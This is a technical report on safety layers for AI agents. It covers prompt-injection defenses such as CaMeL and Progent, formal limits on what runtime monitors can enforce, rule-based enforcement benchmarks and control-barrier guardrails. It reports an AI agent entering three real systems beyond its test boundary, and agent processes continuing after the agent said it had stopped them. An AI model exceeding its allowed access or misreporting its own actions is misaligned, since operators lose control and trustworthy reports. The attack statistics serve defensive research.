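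With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. These figures do not test the formal guarantee, because Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having the system approve every proposed expansion of the rules. The 1.0 percent mostly measures how well a language model writes narrow rules. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5 percent when the initial rules were left unchanged, and 0 percent when a person reviewed those rules and every expansion. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval, which suggests that this review would not be a heavy burden. The quality of the rules remains the weak point. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees rely on correct and complete policies,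 and that people make errors when they write these by hand.

Both defenses do much worse on open-ended work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) created 60 tasks that an agent cannot fully plan in advance, and where some of the instructions it finds along the way are useful, such as a request to log in before paying. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning.

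Each pair of figures in the table compares the agent without and with the defense. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without an attack.

| Defense | Benchmark | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent | AgentDojo, team version | GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| CaMeL in each agent | AgentDojo, team version | GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
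| Multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo, team version | GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 66.0% |
| Multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo, team version | GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.0% | 78.4% → 24.7% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 0.0% | 53.3% → 0.0% |
| Progent | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| Progent | AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 25.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the team benchmark without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL prevented no attacks and lowered task completion by 13.4 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show the model is immune, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. The 13.4-point drop also exceeds Bhattarai and Vu's limit of 10 percent. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the same model's drop was 5.4 points, which is within the limit.

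Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL had written its program before seeing the data. Some runs did worse than leave a task unfinished. When an agent could not find data for the requested dates, it returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program. The setup may also have contributed, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output format. Progent failed because it assigned permissions less accurately when more tools were available, and the errors accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful. Li and colleagues cite the Progent paper under an earlier title, so they may have tested an earlier version.

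This report compares layers at equal usefulness, so a defense that stops every attack but completes no tasks doesn't count as safer. Learned defenses can fail this way too. ProtectAI, a classifier that looks for planted instructions, also reduced GPT-4o to zero completed tasks on AgentDyn. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist such instructions, struck a better balance, completing 55.0 percent of tasks while 9.0 percent of attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Progent completed 25.0 percent of tasks while 1.6 percent of attacks succeeded. Which result is preferable depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Meta SecAlign's might be preferable for a desk that handles $90 refunds, but almost certainly not for one that holds passwords.

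### When the boundary is not in force

In 2026, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini was being tested in a cybersecurity exercise that was meant to be closed. A faulty setting gave the agent internet access, and it got into three real systems before it detected its error and stopped. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, describes the incident in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*.

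Assaraf says the setup lacked four controls outside the model: network isolation, a list of permitted targets, credentials that worked only within the test, and an independent check before each action. His account is second-hand and cites no report, and his team builds the kind of guardrails he recommends, so there is reason for some caution about the details.

If the account is right, the intended boundary was misconfigured and the protection around it was incomplete. No gate examined the agent's actions and wrongly approved them. The incident is therefore not a counterexample to Theorem 4.1, because the theorem requires complete mediation and this system lacked it. But this does little to defend fixed layers, since operators depend on the layer as installed, and a defender can explain away any failure by citing a condition that did not hold.

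The experiments in *Ring-0 by Default* suggest that incomplete installation is not an isolated problem. In the command-line agents tested, one tool enforced a boundary that another did not, and a process could keep running after the agent reported stopping it.

The safety of a fixed layer is a matter of probability too, because people can install it incorrectly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 percent of test environments have an unintended opening to the internet. An operator with 20 environments then has about a 33 percent chance that at least one is open. A wrong setting is also more damaging than an occasional wrong verdict, because it can expose every action until someone notices.

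However, such an error is easier to find than a weakness in a learned filter, which nobody can test on every possible wording of an attack. A technician can try to open an outside connection from inside each environment and check that the attempt fails. If this test catches nine out of ten faulty setups, the operator's chance of having an open environment falls to about 4 percent.

If the misconfigured connection had bypassed an adaptive agent guarding the boundary, that agent could not have stopped the traffic any more than a fixed gate could. Something like judgment helped in this case, because the agent under test realized where it was and stopped, but only after it had entered the systems. A correctly installed, fixed list of permitted targets would have blocked the first connection.

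## Which safety requirements can be written as fixed rules

A list of permitted network targets is easy to write as a fixed rule because a gate can check each connection against the list before allowing it. Operators also have requirements that are harder to check this way, such as that every complaint gets a reply or that the agent never invents a refund policy. Computer scientists have worked out which requirements a monitor can enforce in principle, and a 2026 study counts how many of the requirements people set for AI agents can be enforced by fixed rules.

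### Monitors that can only halt

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analyzed monitors, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties. A requirement is a safety property if every violation can be recognized at a definite step and cannot be undone afterward. "Never refund more than $500" is a safety property because a $501 refund violates it as soon as the refund is issued, and no later action changes that.

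Formally, treat a requirement P as the set of histories it accepts. P is a safety property if, for every history σ outside P, there is a step i such that

σ[..i] followed by τ is outside P, for every continuation τ

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. Schneider derived the limit from what such a monitor can know:

1. The monitor sees only the run in front of it, so the policy has to classify each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
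2. The monitor cannot see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. It therefore can't let a run become unacceptable in the hope that a later step will put it right.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, because a rejection that never arrives stops nothing.

Suppose the shop wants each claim to get the same decision whatever the customer's name. A monitor watching one claim cannot check this, because it would also need to know how the same claim would have been decided under a different name. A monitor can also never report a violation of "Every complaint eventually gets a reply", because a reply could still come however long the customer has waited.

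Adding a 48-hour deadline makes the second requirement a safety property, because once a complaint has gone that long without a reply, the violation can't be undone. But a halting monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after the agent is stopped, and a stopped agent can't reply. Schneider made this point about time limits on access to a shared resource. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

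Operators can often enforce a stricter requirement instead. For example, hiding customers' names from the agent makes equal treatment much more likely, and a simple check on what the agent reads can enforce this. However, a stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs. Schneider noted the extreme case of a policy that accepts no runs, which trivially satisfies every other policy.

The monitor can be very simple. To enforce "send nothing after reading a file", it needs two states, one for before the program reads any file and one for after, and in the second state it blocks the program from sending. As with complete mediation, the difficulty is making the rule cover every way the program can send a message.

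### Monitors that can hold and insert actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. Their edit automaton can also suppress or insert actions. It can therefore hold back an action while the program continues as though the action had gone through, then release it once the sequence of actions turns out to be acceptable.

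Suppose the shop requires every batch of refunds to end with an entry in the audit log. Between the first refund and the entry, the history violates this requirement, but the entry would fix it, so the requirement is not a safety property. A halting monitor would have to stop the agent at the first refund. An edit automaton holds the refunds until the agent writes the entry and then releases everything together, so no refund goes out without an entry.

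Ligatti and colleagues required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the effect of histories that already obey the policy. They proved that edit automata can meet both standards for a class of policies they called renewal properties, provided that a computer can check the policy on finite histories and that the policy allows doing nothing. An endless history satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps reaching points at which the history so far satisfies the property. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so is the audit rule.

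*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) uses a restricted form of edit automata to protect the small computers that run industrial equipment. An algorithm turns a written requirement into a monitor, which suppresses wrong commands from an infected controller and issues correct ones when the controller fails to. The monitor needs no goal or learning to do this. The paper tests the method on a simulated water-treatment plant with five pieces of malware. A fixed monitor can therefore take over some of the governed system's work without becoming an agent, if someone can specify correct operation beforehand.

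Holding an action back works only if its effects can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues gave the example of email. A monitor cannot pretend to have sent a message and see whether the program misuses the reply before deciding whether to send it, because no reply will come until the message is sent.

### Payments that cannot be taken back

AI agents often take actions that cannot be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyzes a gate that must decide on each action before it takes effect and cannot reverse it later. By the paper's definition, the gate enforces a policy only if it prevents every violation, whatever the agent proposes, and never blocks or alters an action in a sequence that complies.

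By Ray's theorem, a deterministic gate can enforce a policy, other than one that forbids everything, if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can tell whether any history so far is acceptable. The gate enforces such a policy by tracking the history and refusing any action that would make the history unacceptable.

His example of a policy that fails is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Consider two sequences of proposals:

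- The agent pays and then confirms.
- The agent pays and never confirms.

The two sequences are identical up to the point where the agent proposes the payment, so a deterministic gate must give the same verdict in both. If it allows the payment, the second sequence violates the policy, and the gate cannot get the money back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with the first sequence, which complies. The general proof has the same structure. If a policy is not a safety property, some forbidden history looks acceptable at every finite step, so a gate that never interferes with acceptable histories allows all of it.

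Ray showed that two obvious repairs fail. Replacing the payment with a different action interferes with the compliant sequence, and replacing it with an equivalent payment does not solve the problem. A gate that decides partly at random also fails, because it must always allow compliant payments and therefore allows the unconfirmed one too.

An edit automaton could enforce this policy by holding the payment until the agent issues the confirmation. This would work for the shop if the confirmation were an email that the agent writes, but not if it were the bank's receipt, which arrives only after the money has moved. Overlapping payments are also a problem if each needs its own confirmation. If the agent always starts a new payment before confirming the last one, there is always at least one unconfirmed payment. Ligatti and colleagues showed that the same pattern, with a program opening and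 closing several resources, falls outside the renewal properties.

The shop could instead adopt the rule "make no new payment while one is unconfirmed". This is a safety property, and the gate only has to store whether a confirmation is outstanding. The rule doesn't guarantee that a confirmation will come, but it limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment. It also delays honest customers when confirmations are slow, so the shop gets fewer misses but more false blocks.

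The theorem also limits adaptive agents that can only pass or refuse payments, so it doesn't count in their favor. Ray extended the limit to any gate that computes its verdict from the history, the proposed action and a fixed set of supplied facts, however complicated the computation. An adaptive agent in that position faces the same two identical sequences. It might reduce losses by predicting which payments are likely to go unconfirmed, but it could not guarantee a confirmation. An agent with wider powers could phone to ask for the missing confirmation, which is a reason to give some component those powers but not to make the gate itself an agent.

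### What the gate has to recognize

Ray illustrated the recognition condition with an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies:

- Never send personal information to a recipient outside an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in one day.
- Send nothing after the user has revoked access.

To enforce the daily limit, the gate needs a running total for each recipient and a trusted clock. To enforce revocation, it needs to record one event. The rule on personal information is also a safety property, since the violation happens at the moment of sending, but enforcing it requires deciding whether a message contains personal information. Ray's theorem assumes that the gate always receives the correct answer, but in practice the answer would come from a fallible classifier, such as the language model in *ActGov*. The theorem also assumes that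 a block has no consequences, although a real agent may respond by trying something else.

More expressive rules are also harder to check before launch. Ray proved that if a rule language includes two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can determine, for every set of rules, whether those rules will ever forbid anything. He also described a restricted language for which a program can always determine this, because counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. Daily limits and revocation can both be written in this language, so an operator can use them and still check the rules automatically, though checking large rule sets may be slow.

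### How many real requirements fit

The theorems do not show how often operators' requirements fall within the limits. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) approached that question through benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to test agents. They searched for papers posted between January 2022 and March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of agents that use tools.

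Of these, 49 (61 percent) state no requirement. In AgentHarm, for instance, an agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, but the instructions don't require it to put safety ahead of the user's request. Another 19 (24 percent) give only general goals with the important words undefined, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only seven contain requirements that someone could check against the agent's actions, and the remaining five were too unclear to classify.

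Five of those seven benchmarks have rules that apply across all their tasks, and all five test agents with a narrow job. Another 20 benchmarks for narrow agents have no such rules. Hong and colleagues planned to write rules for them but found that the expected answers often conflicted. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead qualifies, but in another task it should answer an almost identical question. No consistent rule fits both tasks, and a model judge would have no consistent standard to apply either.

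Benchmarks show what researchers test, which may differ from what companies require. An airline, for example, already has a written refund policy, so checkable requirements are probably less scarce in business than in research.

Hong and colleagues then examined which requirements ordinary program code could enforce in three benchmarks. Two came with written policies. The third, MedAgentBench, had none, so the researchers had language models write one, partly from a description of the assistant's job and tools and partly through an automated analysis of possible hazards. The counts below leave out policy sentences that were not requirements on the agent's behavior.

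| Benchmark | The agent's job | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The medical benchmark lowers the overall share, which would be 86 percent without it. Its policy is the least realistic of the three.

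Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, or 95 percent. Most of these checks compare the details of a tool call with recorded facts, such as whether the customer asking to cancel a ticket owns it. Others reject output in the wrong format, have ordinary code ask the user for confirmation, or display a prewritten reply. The remaining five requirements, all medical, needed a rule about the order of actions or a way to track where information had gone. Many of the simple checks were missing from the benchmarks' own tools. For example, the airline tool would cancel a flight that the customer had already taken, because the rule against it existed only in the instructions to the model.

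Hong and colleagues regard 74 percent as a lower bound, since they considered only six kinds of check and others may exist. But the figure is a share of requirements and doesn't measure how much harm each one prevents. If the other 26 percent cover the most harmful mistakes, a layer that enforces every requirement it can may prevent less than half of the expected harm.

### The requirements that resisted

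Four kinds of requirement could not be turned into rules:

- **Style of communication.** A medical assistant should stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgments.
- **No invented information.** The airline agent should tell customers only what they or its tools have supplied.
- **Following a procedure.** The agent should ask for a customer's details before it asks about the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, which leaves open what counts as asking.

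A fixed gate can't enforce the requirements in these examples, mostly because it would have to understand free text to recognize a violation. The limit that Schneider found is not the main obstacle, because these requirements are in principle safety properties. The agent breaks "never invent a policy" when it sends a message with an invented refund policy, and it breaks a required order of questions when it asks one too early.

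Some of these failures can be expensive. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled. A check on refund transactions would not have prevented the misleading answer.

An operator can sometimes rewrite a requirement so that a fixed rule can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the booking agent into several agents that work in sequence, so that the one asking about the trip starts only after another has collected the customer's details. They also suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Ordinary code can enforce this without error, but a customer who writes "you owe me for the hotel" would get nothing until someone told them which word to send. Hong and colleagues present such rewriting as a trade-off between implementation cost and remaining risk, and suggest model judges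 for important requirements that are hard to rewrite this way.

### What happened when agents ran with the rules

In the last part of the study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without rules enforced in code. Every agent had the full policy in its instructions, so the comparison tests what enforcement adds to telling a model the rules. Another language model played the user. For MedAgentBench, they wrote rules for 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

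The table shows the share of runs without enforcement that broke at least one enforceable requirement, and the share of tasks completed on the first attempt without and with enforcement.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs with a violation, without enforcement | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (50 tasks) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| τ²-Bench (50 tasks) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
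| CAR-bench (100 tasks) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| MedAgentBench (300 tasks), specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |
| MedAgentBench (300 tasks), generic tools | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% → 67% |
| Medical tasks with a manipulative user (50), specific tools | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured |
| Medical tasks with a manipulative user (50), generic tools | GPT-5 | 78% | not measured |

The paper reports zero violations in every case where the rules were enforced. The rules reject every call that breaks them, and Hong and colleagues used the same rules to count violations, so this result was guaranteed and is not an experimental finding. The count would still be zero if a rule were wrong, like the AWS example that rejects a refund of exactly $500. The count also excludes the requirements that could not be written as fixed rules.

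CAR-bench provides a partly independent check because it has its own measure of whether an agent followed the policy throughout a task. Compliance on that measure, which relies partly on a language model's judgment, rose from 83 to 97 percent.

The figures without enforcement are real measurements, but getting them took an extra step because some rules need information that the original tools did not take as input. Checking who owns a ticket, for example, requires the customer's ID, but the original cancellation tool takes only the ticket number. So Hong and colleagues paused the run, had the model repeat the call with the missing information, checked that call, and then let the original run continue. If the model could not supply the information, they counted the run as a violation. Some counted violations may therefore be calls that could not be checked rather than calls that would have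 done harm.

Task completion rose in every comparison, but the evidence for an improvement is weaker than the evidence against a large loss. The gain for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench was one task out of 50, and only the gains on CAR-bench and over the medical agent with specific tools were statistically significant. After reading the records of the runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that completion rose because a blocked agent receives a message explaining which requirement it broke and often then finds an acceptable way to finish the task. This is consistent with *Reason Less, Verify More*, in which database checks also raised task success.

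A better model can reduce violations without any enforcement. On τ²-Bench, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the violation rate from 52 to 20 percent and raised task completion by 32 points, while the rules raised GPT-4o's completion by 12. The true drop in violations may be smaller, because another 10 percent of GPT-5's runs could not be classified. Hong and colleagues did not test newer models such as GPT-5.5, so the current rate may be lower. But with the same specific medical tools, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 23 percent on ordinary tasks with cooperative users to 62 percent on tasks where users tried to manipulate it.

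The experiment had no condition in which a model judge reviewed the agent's actions. It shows that enforcing a rule in code is more reliable than leaving it in the instructions, but a judge might have caught many of the same violations, with some delay and errors. Hong and colleagues argue that a judge would leave a residual risk that code does not, which is true for any correctly written rule. The size of that risk on these tasks is unknown.

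The agents also had narrow jobs. The airline agent has 16 tools and cannot browse the web or run programs, so its designers could list most of what might go wrong. Progent did much worse on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, but there a language model wrote new rules for each task, while Hong and colleagues wrote theirs once for an agent whose tools they knew in advance. The shop's refund desk is much more like the airline agent than a general assistant with access to someone's whole computer.

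## How allowing, dampening and blocking change what happens

When the refund desk's gate blocks a payment, the money stays in the shop's account and the customer waits. Little else happens, so blocking is the cautious choice. Ray's theorem similarly assumes that a block has no consequences. But many AI systems take part in processes that continue whether or not anyone acts, and blocking a command does not stop those processes.

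### When doing nothing is unsafe

Suppose an AI agent is steering a car along a busy highway and its governance layer flags the next steering command as possibly unsafe. If the layer blocks only that command, the car continues at full speed with nobody steering. If blocking means stopping the car, it stops in a traffic lane with trucks approaching from behind. Both outcomes are dangerous, and a list of forbidden commands does not specify which one will occur.

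In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to guardrails that respond to danger by refusing to act. In one of their test cases, which involves no physical danger, a shopping agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. In one run, the cart holds seven items totaling $469.89, and the agent can remove at most five. A layer that blocked every removal would leave the cart $419.89 over budget.

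A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, removed items costing $68.50, $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99, which left a total of $118.98. Every removal lowered the total, so a check on single actions would probably have approved all five. But removing the $14.47 item made it impossible to meet the $50 budget with the two removals left. Even keeping only the two cheapest remaining items, at $34.00 and $16.99, would have been 99 cents over.

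A good layer therefore has to recognize the point after which failure is unavoidable. Pandya and colleagues define it with a margin that measures the distance from failure, such as the distance from a car to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state s is

V(s) = max over policies of [min over future times t of margin(s_t)]

V(s) is the closest the system will ever come to failure if it does everything possible to avoid it. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable.

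The definition takes the maximum over available policies, and a layer that can only block can intervene only by withholding commands. Without relying on the governed system, it can therefore guarantee safety only in states where the process stays safe when left alone. This is true of nearly every state of a refund desk but very few states of a car on a highway.

### Supplying a safe alternative

The Simplex architecture, one of the forerunners of Qin and colleagues' layer for robots, adds a second controller that can take over:

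1. A complex controller, which may be a learned one, proposes a command.
2. A switch checks whether a simple controller, whose behavior engineers have verified, could still keep the system safe after that command.
3. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

The switch has to act early. A car traveling at 30 meters per second and braking at 6 meters per second squared needs 75 meters to stop. If the simple controller can only brake, it has to take over before the gap to an obstacle falls below that distance, even if the complex controller was about to change lanes safely. A limited fallback therefore leads to more unnecessary interventions.

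The design also needs a safe response that is simple enough to verify. Braking in a straight line is simple, but it can leave the car in a live lane. Pulling onto the shoulder is usually better, but software that finds the shoulder and a gap in the traffic is much harder to verify. For an office agent, the safe response is often simple, since the layer can hold the action and notify a person.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for calculating when to step in. It was designed for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Before the system starts, a program builds a "shield" from written safety requirements and a rough model of how the environment can respond. The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what happens next, the system chooses an action, and the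 system loses if it ever violates a requirement. The program finds every state from which the system can always avoid losing, and the shield permits only actions certain to lead to another such state.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Water enters at 1 to 2 liters per second when the valve is open and leaves at 0 to 1 liter per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because at 94 liters, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring it to 100. When the level is too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 liters, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank dry.

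The valve is always either open or closed, so forbidding one setting means commanding the other. A layer governing the valve can't avoid acting, and its designers have to decide which setting is safer in each state.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. It can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing any unsafe choice. In the second arrangement, the learner can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. This stays closer to the learner's policy than a fixed substitute would. However, the learner may never stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

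A shield takes into account what could happen later, but all the planning is done before launch. For the water tank, the program solved a game with 602 states, and the shield only applies the solution. The shield is deterministic, and nothing in the game rewards it for staying switched on or gaining influence. A governance layer can therefore use planning without pursuing a goal while it runs.

The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If water entered at 3 liters per second, the tank could overflow even though the shield was working as designed. In the game, this is a win for the system, because the environment has broken the assumptions. Later work, including *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), develops shields that learn their model. Learning could correct a wrong assumption about the inflow, but the protection would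 then depend on how well the shield had learned.

### Dampening with a barrier function

Many commands are quantities, such as a speed or a pumping rate, and a layer can reduce them without blocking them. Control engineers do this precisely with control barrier functions, which *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed with cars in mind. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the method with adaptive cruise control. The driver sets a speed, but the car must also keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. When the two conflict, the controller slows the car to keep the distance.

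The method starts with a function h(x) that is positive when the system is inside its limits and zero at the limit. The filter then requires

rate of change of h(x) ≥ −α × h(x)

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the limit quickly while it is far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the request, as in the version given by *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026). A request that already meets the condition goes through unchanged, so the same calculation decides whether to allow a command and how much to dampen it.

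Take a second tank, filled by a pump that can run at any rate. Let x be the level in liters, with a limit of 100, and let u be the pumping rate. With h(x) = 100 − x and α = 0.5, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(100 − x). If an agent keeps requesting a rate of 8, the filter responds as follows:

| Level x | Highest permitted rate | Rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 8 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 |
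| 100 | 0 | 0 |

From 90 liters, the remaining space shrinks by about 39 percent per unit of time, so in theory the level approaches 100 liters without reaching it.

The shop could use the same idea to slow its refunds as the month's total approaches a budget. But dampening assumes that a smaller version of an action is less harmful, which is not always true. A transfer that takes money out of one account and stops before paying it into another is worse than a completed transfer or no transfer at all. The layer should either allow or block actions like this.

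### When the model leaves out a drift

Now suppose the second tank is outdoors and rain adds 2 liters per unit of time, which the filter's designers left out of their model. The level then changes at a rate of u + 2.

Consider first a filter that can reverse the pump. Above 100 liters, the highest permitted rate is negative, so the pump removes water. The level stops rising when the pump removes water as fast as the rain adds it:

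0.5(100 − x) = −2, so x = 104

The tank exceeds its limit by 4 liters and stays there. If the filter can only reduce the rate to zero, the pump stops at 100 liters, but the rain continues. The tank overflows even though the filter has blocked every request to add water, and five units of time after the pump stops, the level is 110 liters and still rising.

Xu and colleagues give a general result that covers the first case. If a lasting disturbance is small enough, the system settles inside an enlarged version of its safe set, and the enlargement grows with the disturbance. For the tank, the excess is the drift divided by α, or 2/0.5 = 4. Designers who know that the drift never exceeds 2 can set the filter's limit at 96 so that the level settles at 100.

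A filter could also estimate the drift from its own measurements and account for it. This is a good use of learning in a governance layer, but even a perfect estimate would not help a filter that can't reverse the pump.

Engineers can sometimes discover this problem before launch. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, h is a control barrier function only if every state under consideration has an available command that meets the condition. With rain falling and the tank at 100 liters, the condition requires a pumping rate of −2 or lower, which a pump that only adds water can't provide. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of conflict between safety requirements and the limits of the equipment, and derives tests for linear systems that identify where a suitable command exists. Engineers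 can therefore check whether a layer has enough power for its task in some simple systems, but nobody has comparable equations for an office agent.

The power to reverse the pump also creates a risk. If the sensor sticks at 120 liters, the reversing filter will pump out 10 liters per unit of time and empty a full tank after 12.5 units, even with the rain. The weaker filter would only switch off the pump. Preventing a layer from acting removes some risks but also some remedies, and which matters more depends on whether drift or false readings are more likely.

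Limiting how strongly the filter can act can be a reasonable compromise. Suppose it can remove at most 3 liters per unit of time. It can still hold the level at 104 against the rain, but with the stuck sensor, a full tank would take 100 units of time to empty, so people would have much longer to notice.

Lanotte and colleagues let their industrial monitors, which are edit automata, issue commands, but restrict them in other ways. Each monitor runs on separate hardware without internet or USB access, and nobody may reconfigure it during operation. Operators can upgrade the controller it supervises without changing the monitor. These restrictions do not protect against the stuck sensor, because Lanotte and colleagues assume that arriving sensor signals are genuine.

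### ReGuard and LlamaGuard in simulated driving

Pandya and colleagues tested whether a guardrail that takes over does better than one that refuses. Their simulated car moves at a constant 10 meters per second and has no brake. Every half second, a language model reads a description of the car's position, two round obstacles and the edges of the track, and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. A run succeeds if the car reaches the end without hitting an obstacle or leaving the track.

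The guardrail, ReGuard, is a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator. The training signal was the distance to the nearest obstacle or track edge, and the model learned to estimate a version of V(s) that also accounts for reaching the goal. If this estimate is positive for the agent's proposed action, ReGuard lets the action through. Otherwise, it substitutes the steering choice that it estimates to be safest.

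The researchers first let ReGuard and several other models drive alone, to measure how well each could steer:

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller given exact simulator data | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained to match that controller's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
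| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to matching the controller that had exact data, although ReGuard received only text. Its lead over the general-purpose models may not last, because those models were not trained for this task and newer ones are more capable.

In the main comparison, ReGuard and LlamaGuard each supervised Llama models with about one, three and eight billion parameters. LlamaGuard is a classifier that normally flags unsafe text. Pandya and colleagues trained an equivalent for driving on examples labeled by whether the next step would end in failure. When this classifier detected danger, it stopped the run.

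ReGuard produced the highest success rate with all three drivers, and the same trained guardrail worked for each of them. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but its success rate was no higher than the unguarded drivers'. The success, failure and intervention rates appear only in plots, without printed numbers, so the size of the differences is uncertain. The intervention rate is the share of time steps at which the guardrail stepped in. A high rate isn't necessarily a fault, since a weak driver needs more correction.

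LlamaGuard's low failure rate is misleading because ending a simulation just before a crash counts as avoiding failure, while a real car at 10 meters per second would keep moving. LlamaGuard also gains little when compared at equal usefulness, since a run it stops never reaches the goal.

Pandya and colleagues added a way to recover by pairing LlamaGuard with the model that had reached the goal 81.9 percent of the time when driving alone, but success still did not rise substantially. They attribute this to late warnings. LlamaGuard had learned to recognize actions that cause a crash at the next step, but not actions that make a later crash unavoidable.

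In the simulation, this leaves little time to turn. The car has a turning radius of 12 meters and the obstacles have a radius of 10 meters, so a car heading for the center of an obstacle has to start turning more than 8 meters before the edge. The car travels about 5 meters per decision, so a monitor that looks only one decision ahead warns too late for the car to avoid the obstacle.

### A guardrail that advises a person

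Another experiment does report numerical intervention rates. A language model played a human driver, and ReGuard could intervene only by offering written advice when it judged the driver's intended action unsafe. One version of the driver had no special instructions, while the other followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise did the opposite.

| Simulated driver | Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed | Steps with an intervention |
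|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | None | 44.9% | 54.7% | – |
| No special instructions | ReGuard | 64.2% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | None | 26.4% | 67.8% | – |
| Follows only urgent advice | ReGuard | 41.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

These results mostly measure persuasion, because the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering choice each time. ReGuard adapted its advice to the driver. In one example, its advice to the ordinary driver was that turning left would lead toward the goal, while its advice to the other driver was to steer "RIGHT immediately" because of the danger ahead. Adapting the advice is useful when it is correct, but a layer that learns how to influence its users is very different from a fixed controller with three verdicts.

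### Why the result favors neither pure design

ReGuard chooses its own steering commands and learned to do so by trial and error, which many supporters of fixed controllers would forbid. But it lacks some features of an adaptive agent, since the researchers trained it for one fixed safety requirement and used the same guardrail throughout the driving comparison. LlamaGuard, a classifier, is also learned, so the experiment compares two learned systems with different powers and training. It supports looking further ahead and having a recovery action, but it doesn't show that either has to be learned.

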